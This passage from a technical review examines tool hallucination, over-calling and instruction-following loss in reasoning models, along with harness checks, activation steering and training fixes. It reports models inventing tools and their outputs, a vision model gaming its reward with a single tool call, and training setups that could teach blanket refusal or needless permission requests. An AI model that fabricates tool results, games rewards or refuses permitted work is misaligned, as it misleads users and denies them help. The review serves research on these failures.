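The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to call tools it doesn't have, but this barely helped Yin and colleagues' tool-trained 7B model. Its hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5% when no tool was available, and from 100% to 98.9% when the available tool was irrelevant. Its reward on ordinary tool tasks fell only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.44.

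The test with an irrelevant tool was not a fair test of the warning, though, because the warning forbids tools that the developer hasn't provided, and in that test the developer had provided the tool. A better warning would tell the model to check whether the tool can do what the user asked and to say so if it can't.

Wording matters more in models without such a strong tendency. When Ke and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with thinking off, it missed fewer calls and over-called less with an emphatic prompt than with a neutral one. A short guarded prompt prevented most missed calls but increased over-calling. Builders who change the warning therefore need to measure both missed calls and over-calling.

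A warning written for an older, error-prone model could make a newer one skip tool calls it should make. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better but is also more sensitive to them, so that an unclear line in an instruction file can make it stop and ask for permission. The company recommends checking such files for conflicts and stating which instructions take priority.

### Checking a call before it runs

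A harness doesn't need the model's cooperation to reject a bad call. It can check each one in order:

1. Does the text parse?
2. Is the function on the list for this request?
3. Are all the required arguments present, with the right types and allowed values?
4. Does the call obey the product's own rules, such as a refund limit or a need for approval?

If a check fails, the harness returns the reason as a tool result so that the model can try again. For the invented weather function, that might be:

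`{"error": "weather.get_history is not available. Choose a listed function, or tell the user that none fits."}`

The second option matters because an error that only lists other functions might lead the model to call an irrelevant one. The harness should also add the error to the end of the conversation and leave the bad call in place. If it deletes the call and then sends back thinking that came after it, Fable 5.2 rejects the request. As in any tool loop, the harness needs to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

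There is little direct evidence on how often models repair a call after an error, but individual cases show that they sometimes don't. The small orchestrator studied by Żywot and colleagues called the same nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row, and some of the welding agents received errors and answered anyway. A harness therefore needs a limit on retries, after which it stops or passes the task to a person.

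These checks add far fewer model calls than self-reflection because only failures require another call. If 50 of 1,000 calls fail, retrying each failure once adds 50 model calls, while self-reflection adds 1,000.

The same approach works for constraints that a program can check. Code can count words or find commas, then prompt the model again if the answer breaks the constraint. It can sometimes fix the answer directly, for example by removing a full stop after a required closing phrase. But a fix can also damage other parts of the answer. Converting an answer to lowercase is harmless in a poem but could break a web address.

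Wrong calls that look valid are harder to catch. A harness would accept the Berlin call with swapped coordinates unless it checked that the location was in the right country. It would also accept GPT-4o's cancellation of a whole order, because the customer had agreed to it without knowing what else the order contained. Before running a call that is hard to undo, the harness can show the user exactly what the call will do.

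### Detecting errors from the model's activity

Ke and colleagues built a system that tries to catch the decision to call, or not to call, before the model has written anything. With thinking off, it works like this:

1. As the model finishes reading the request, the system records the activity of a few dozen neurons in the model's MLP components.
2. One detector estimates the risk of over-calling and another the risk of a missed call.
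3. If the risk of over-calling is above a threshold, the system pushes the model's activity toward not calling. Otherwise, if the risk of a missed call is too high, it pushes toward calling.
4. If neither risk is high, it changes nothing.

Each detector is a simple weighted sum. If $z$ lists how strongly the chosen neurons contribute, the estimated risk is

$$p = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The correction adds a vector to the MLP output of each affected layer:

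$$\widetilde{\text{MLP}}^{(l)} = \text{MLP}^{(l)} + \alpha\,\gamma^{(l)}\,\hat{d}^{(l)}$$

The direction $\hat{d}^{(l)}$ is the average difference between correct and failed runs, $\gamma^{(l)}$ matches the layer's normal scale, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The system applies the direction at the last token of the prompt and the first five tokens of the response.

Across six models, the average rate of over-calling fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1% of the requests that needed one. Half of the gain in correct calls came from Gemma-3-4B, which started at 7.8%. The other five models gained about 8 points on average.

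The results for Qwen3-4B show which parts of the system matter:

| Correction | Over-calling (%) | Correct call when needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 75.6 |
| Push every request away from calling, at half strength | 5.6 | 71.1 |
| Full system, but with the flags shuffled among requests | 24.3 | 71.1 |
| Random push on the flagged requests | 5.6 | 80.0 |
| Full system | 3.4 | 91.1 |

Even a push in a random direction removed most of the over-calling when applied to the right requests. Most of that improvement therefore comes from detecting those requests, and a builder might do nearly as well by withholding the tools from flagged requests. The direction matters more for recovering missed calls, but the percentages imply that the test included only about 45 such requests, so the full system's gain is about seven requests.

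A bigger gap in the evidence for reasoning models is that Ke and colleagues tested the correction only with thinking off. They did test detection with thinking on, reading the neurons just before the thinking ends. In Qwen3-4B, the detector for over-calling had an AUC of 0.99 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. AUC here is the chance that the detector rates a request the model mishandles as riskier than one it handles correctly. Both figures exclude requests on which the model called a tool only some of the time, which are probably the hardest to predict.

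The correction doesn't improve arguments. A third detector reads the finished call and identifies bad argument values with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90. A harness could use this detector to block a call, flag it or request a new one, but Ke and colleagues didn't test any of these uses.

The system needs open weights and serving software that can read and change the model's internal activity, which rules out hosted models such as Claude and GPT-6. It also needs labelled failures from each model. The over-calling detector used 829 training prompts for Qwen3, with eight responses to each, and 1,878 for Llama-3.1-8B.

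### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Remedy to try first | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning breaks constraints | Remove the prompt to reason | Loses the requests that reasoning would have fixed |
| Reasoning helps some requests and breaks others | Classifier that turns it on or off | Two scored responses per training request, and a new classifier for each model |
| Broken constraint that code can check | Check the answer, then fix or regenerate it | One checker per constraint, and a model call per retry |
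| Broken constraint that code can't check | Self-reflection | Twice the model calls, and often worse results on complex instructions |
| Constraint lost during long thinking | Repeat it after the thinking | Control of the generated text, and fewer correct answers |
| Wrong function from the list | Name the function first | Tested only on small chat models |
| Invented function or unreadable call | Constrained decoding, or a check before execution | Doesn't ensure the right function or values |
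| Wrong argument values | Checks on types, ranges and product rules | Misses values that look valid |
| Over-calling or missed calls, hosted model | Clearer prompt that allows the model to decline | Can trade one error for the other, and does little against a trained habit |
| Over-calling or missed calls, open weights | Detector with correction of flagged requests | Hundreds of labelled prompts per model, and correction untested with thinking on |

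## Can training keep both reasoning and reliability?

Training can largely preserve both reasoning and instruction following. DeepSeek-AI and the Qwen Team both added general training after the reasoning stages, and their models then followed instructions much better with little or no loss in mathematics. Tool hallucination is harder to reduce without side effects. In one 7B model, preference training cut it by about a third, but the model also got worse at using tools.

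### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, DeepSeek-AI acknowledged that R1 fell short of DeepSeek-V3 in function calling, JSON output, multi-turn conversation and complex role-play. In a later version, it added that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. The company expected to fix this in its next model because it thought a training environment for tool use would not be hard to build. R1's weakness may have come from too little training in tool use rather than from reasoning itself.

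The gap is also small on BFCL, the usual benchmark. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists scores on version 3 of 57.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 56.9% for R1. DeepSeek-AI's own assessment could still be right, because models with similar overall scores can differ in individual categories.

DeepSeek-AI also published scores for R1 at each stage of development. R1-Zero, in the first row, is a separate run from the same base model.

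| Checkpoint | Latest training | IFEval, by prompt (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning only | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| R1, first stage | Supervised, a small set of long chains of thought | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| R1, second stage | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| R1, third stage | Supervised, reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general data | 83.3 | 79.8 |

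In the second stage of R1's training, reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by 15 points and left the IFEval score unchanged. Huan and colleagues found the same in a much smaller experiment. R1's last two stages raised the IFEval score by 11 points and also raised the AIME score. Each stage changed several things at once, so we can't tell which data helped, but nothing in these scores suggests that R1 had to give up reasoning to follow instructions.

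### What general training did to each Qwen3 mode

Qwen3-32B scored 73.0% on IFEval at the end of its reasoning training. The Qwen Team then trained it in two more stages. The first used supervised training to teach the model to answer both with and without thinking. The model itself generated the thinking examples, which helped protect its reasoning. The examples without thinking covered general tasks such as writing, translation and instruction following.

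The second stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring. For tool use, the model worked through complete multi-turn tasks in which the tools actually ran.

| Test | After reasoning training, thinking on | After supervised stage, thinking on | Final, thinking on | Final, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, by prompt | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
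| Writing to a set length (in-house) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| Tool use (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| BFCL version 3 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |

With thinking on, the model gained 12 points on IFEval and lost 2.4 on the AIME, which is less than one problem out of 30. The team suspected that the broader training had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss.

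The gain in tool use is harder to judge because the score rose by 22 points on the team's private test but by only 1.3 on BFCL. The private test may be closer to what the model had practised. In both modes, the finished model still failed about half of Yin and colleagues' requests with an irrelevant tool, so practice at calling tools evidently didn't teach it when to decline.

Writing to a set length is the only test in the table where thinking clearly hurts the finished model, by 14 points. That fits poorly with Senthil Kumar's finding that thinking helps Qwen3 with word counts, but the two tests score length differently. The private test measures how far creative writing is from its target length, while IFEval only checks whether a response meets a length limit.

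The two sources also disagree about IFEval as a whole. All eight Qwen3 models tested by the Qwen Team scored 0.2 to 4.7 points higher with thinking on. Senthil Kumar tested five of the same models, and all five scored lower with thinking on. Senthil Kumar's scores were 6 to 8 points below the team's with thinking off, and 9 to 14 points below with thinking on. The decoding settings may explain much of the disagreement, because the team used random sampling and Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding. If so, the small loss from thinking in Qwen3 depends on the decoding settings a builder chooses.

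Reinforcement learning with tools can also create new tool-calling problems. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), early versions of these vision-language models learned to make a single tool call whatever the task required, because that was enough to earn the rewards for a correct answer and coherent reasoning. The developers added a third reward, which compares the number of calls with an expert's estimate of how many the task needs. This reward discourages making too few or too many calls, but it doesn't measure whether the model chose the right tool.

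### Rewarding compliance directly

The obvious way to get a model to follow instructions is to reward it for doing so. In *VerIF*, a team at Tsinghua University did this with about 22,000 instructions, which had an average of 6.2 constraints each. The team wanted the constraints to be realistic. For most of them, it took an existing response, had a language model list constraints that the response already met, and added those to the original instruction.

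A program checks constraints on length, format and keywords. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges the rest, such as tone. Each check gives 1 if the response meets all its constraints and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{code}} + R_{\text{judge}}}{2}$$

Suppose the user wants a formal letter of under 100 words that mentions Berlin. A chatty 90-word letter that mentions Berlin scores 0.5.

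The reward is quite rough. Given pairs of responses in which one followed the instruction better, the combined check identified the better one 58.1% of the time. Code alone managed 48.6% and QwQ-32B alone 37.4%, probably because both responses often got the same score. Training still worked well, both for a distilled reasoning model and for an ordinary chat model:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | TULU 3 SFT (chat model) |
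|---|---|---|
| IFEval, by prompt | 59.9 → 75.6 | 68.4 → 84.5 |
| Multi-IF, third turn of a conversation | 32.7 → 41.9 | 40.3 → 54.0 |
| SysBench, following a system prompt | 16.9 → 26.5 | 33.2 → 54.7 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 87.0 → 90.0 | 78.8 → 83.4 |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad problems | 35.0 → 33.6 | 11.4 → 12.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 54.3 → 54.8 | 36.4 → 36.0 |

The distilled model beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 71.5% on IFEval and lost little or nothing elsewhere. The improvement carried over to longer and multilingual conversations, even though the training data contained only single English requests.

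Before training, both models scored over 20% better on IFEval when they had 64 attempts at each prompt and any success counted. They could already produce compliant answers, but not reliably, and reinforcement learning is good at correcting that kind of weakness. Supervised training seems riskier, because when Kwon and colleagues used it to teach a model to follow instructions in its thinking, the model lost accuracy. The team didn't test tool calls.

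### Replaying older tasks

Another approach is to keep training the model on old skills while it learns to reason. In their version, RECAP, Phan and colleagues mixed perception tasks and general supervised data into the reasoning training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then adjusted the weight of each training objective.

The weight of objective $k$ out of $K$ is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K e^{(c_k + i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(c_j + i_j)/T}}$$

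Here $c_k$ is the objective's average loss in the previous stretch of training divided by its loss in the latest one, so it is above 1 while the model is improving. $i_k$ measures how much the loss fluctuates, and $T$ controls how strongly the weights respond. An objective the model has mastered, such as using the required answer format, gets less weight.

The table gives scores on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark the object that a question describes, and on two tests of reasoning about images:

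| Training | LISA | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 25.55 | 26.29 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 33.87 | 40.74 |
| Reasoning and replay, equal weights | 65.18 | 31.91 | 36.07 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 34.15 | 40.83 |

Replay with equal weights removed the loss on LISA but gave up some of the gain in reasoning. RECAP also avoided the loss, and it kept the reasoning gain. This benefit is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights. With the study's setting of $T = 5$, an objective that fluctuates by 0.3 gets only 6% more weight than one that has settled completely, because $e^{0.3/5} \approx 1.06$. The evidence is therefore stronger for replay than for the weighting formula.

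Shen and colleagues instead replayed the model's own earlier successes on the task it was still learning. When they added these to the ordered supervised training that had caused the most forgetting, forgetting fell in all six combinations of model and subject, while final accuracy rose in three and fell in three. In reinforcement learning, replay kept final accuracy about the same or improved it.

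Neither study measured instruction following or tool hallucination. The principle should carry over, but a developer would have to replay examples of the skill at risk. For tool use, those examples include requests that the model should decline.

### Recovering skills from earlier checkpoints

Developers normally keep the best checkpoint of a training run and discard the rest. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that the discarded checkpoints can solve problems the best one can't. They trained a 3B model to answer questions with a search tool and saved 100 checkpoints. The last one answered 2,808 validation questions correctly, but 4,553 questions were each answered correctly by at least three checkpoints.

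Luck must account for part of that gap. If a model had a constant 5% chance of answering a question correctly at each checkpoint, there would be an 88% chance that at least three of 100 checkpoints got it right, even though the model's skill never changed.

To recover what was lost, they used on-policy distillation, in which the student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own text:

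1. Start with the best checkpoint as the student and treat all the saved checkpoints as possible teachers.
2. Choose the teacher that solves the most problems the student currently fails, giving extra weight to problems that have gone unsolved for longer.
3. Have both attempt a batch of training problems, and keep the student's failed attempts on problems where the teacher does better.
4. At each token the student wrote, move its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.
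5. After a set number of steps, test the student again and choose a new teacher.

Average accuracy on seven sets of search questions rose from 35.6% to 38.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 38.8% to 46.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 47.8% to 50.4% for Qwen3-4B. On one of the sets, most of the 3B model's gain depended on the filter in step 3. Its score rose from 42.1% to 45.4% with the full method, but only to 42.7% without the filter.

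The method also causes some forgetting. On 2,000 validation questions, Qwen3-4B recovered 60 answers but lost 45 that it had previously got right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six, and Bian and colleagues used the same questions to choose the student's best checkpoint. The gains on the separate test sets are therefore better evidence that the method works.

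The Qwen Team also used on-policy distillation for its smaller models, after first training them to imitate answers both with and without thinking. Qwen3-8B scored 85.0% on IFEval with thinking on, while DeepSeek's distilled 14B and 32B models, which learned by imitation alone, scored about 72.5%. The starting models also differ, but the comparison shows that a distilled model doesn't have to be bad at following instructions.

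### Training in the harness the agent will use

An agent may learn tool use in a simple training loop but then have to work in a much more complicated harness. *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead trained agents inside real harnesses. A small program sits between the harness and the model, passes requests back and forth, and records them as training data. Each task runs in its own container on a remote server.

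Researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking first with supervised learning on 892 successful runs by a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning on 343 everyday office tasks. On ClawEval, a test of such tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share solved in all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%. The share solved at least once rose only from 52.1% to 55.9%, so most of the improvement was in consistency.

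The model also used dedicated tools more often and the general shell, which can run any command, less often. In 100 runs from each version in the ZeroClaw harness, shell calls fell from 22.6% of all calls to 13.9%. This makes an agent easier to supervise, because a harness can check a dedicated tool's arguments much more easily than an arbitrary command. The model became more likely to read back what it had written, but it remained poor at recovering from failed commands.

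The choice of training harness made a big difference. These are average success rates on ClawEval, in percent:

| Harnesses used in training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone helped a little in the other two harnesses, but most of the gain in Codex came from training in Codex. A builder who moves the same model to another harness could therefore lose much of the benefit of training.

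Yu and colleagues discarded any run that ended in a network fault, a harness crash or a timeout, so that the model wouldn't learn from failures it hadn't caused. But a model can cause a timeout by thinking for too long. Because this rule doesn't penalize those runs, it could encourage overthinking.

### Preference training against tool hallucination

Yin and colleagues tried to repair the 7B model whose tool training had raised its hallucination rate to 90.2%. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. There were two kinds of pair:

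| Situation | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| The necessary tool is missing | Admits that it can't make the call | Invents the tool and its output |
| The necessary tool is available | Calls it correctly | Refuses to answer |

The second kind is there to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. If $y^+$ is the preferred response to request $x$, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before DPO, the standard loss is

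$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to the gap between the two responses. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

DPO lowered the hallucination rate to 55.8% with no tool and 71.4% with an irrelevant one, and reduced the reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Comparing the result with the other versions of the model puts these numbers in context:

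| Version | No tool (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Tool training without thinking | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Tool training with thinking, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |
| Tool training with thinking | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

DPO undid a little over 60% of the rise in hallucination and just under half of the gain in tool use. In all four versions, a higher reward goes with more hallucination. Yin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility".

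One run on one 7B model is too little evidence to conclude that a trade-off is unavoidable. They would have to show that no other training does better, and they acknowledge that they tested only DPO and a warning in the prompt. Even within DPO, they could have varied $\beta$, the number of pairs or the balance between the two kinds of pairs. All four versions also share a starting model, and every question in the tool training needed a tool.

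DPO may also have reduced the model's skill for reasons unrelated to honesty. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can lower the loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. A correct tool call could become less likely even as the preferred response. The pairs also teach the model whether to make a call, while the tool tasks require it to alternate between thinking and calling tools until it reaches an answer.

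Sorting the failures on tool tasks would help separate these explanations. If the model mostly refused to call tools it had, the training had made it too cautious. If it made the calls but used the results badly, it had forgotten part of the skill, and replay might bring that back.

### Rewarding correct calls and correct refusals together

A more direct approach would be to include impossible requests in the tool training itself. Developers can easily make them by removing the tool that an ordinary training question needs. The model would earn a reward of 1 for a correct call that leads to the right answer when the tool is available, or for an honest refusal when it isn't.

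If too many training requests are impossible, the model may learn to refuse everything. Let $u$ be the share of requests with the tool removed, and $p$ the model's chance of success when it has the tool. A model that always calls the tool gets an average reward of $(1-u)p$, and one that always refuses gets $u$. With $p = 0.6$ and an even split, always calling gets 0.3 and always refusing gets 0.5, so a model that can't yet tell the requests apart would do better by refusing everything. If only 20% of requests are impossible, always calling gets 0.48 and always refusing gets 0.2. A model that refused only the impossible requests would get 0.68.

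OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken or missing tools, and it made far fewer false claims than o3. But comparing two different models can't show how much this training reduced tool-using skill, if at all. A developer could measure that by training two copies of one model on the same tool tasks, adding tasks with broken or missing tools for only one copy, and scoring both on unnecessary calls, missed calls and completed tasks.
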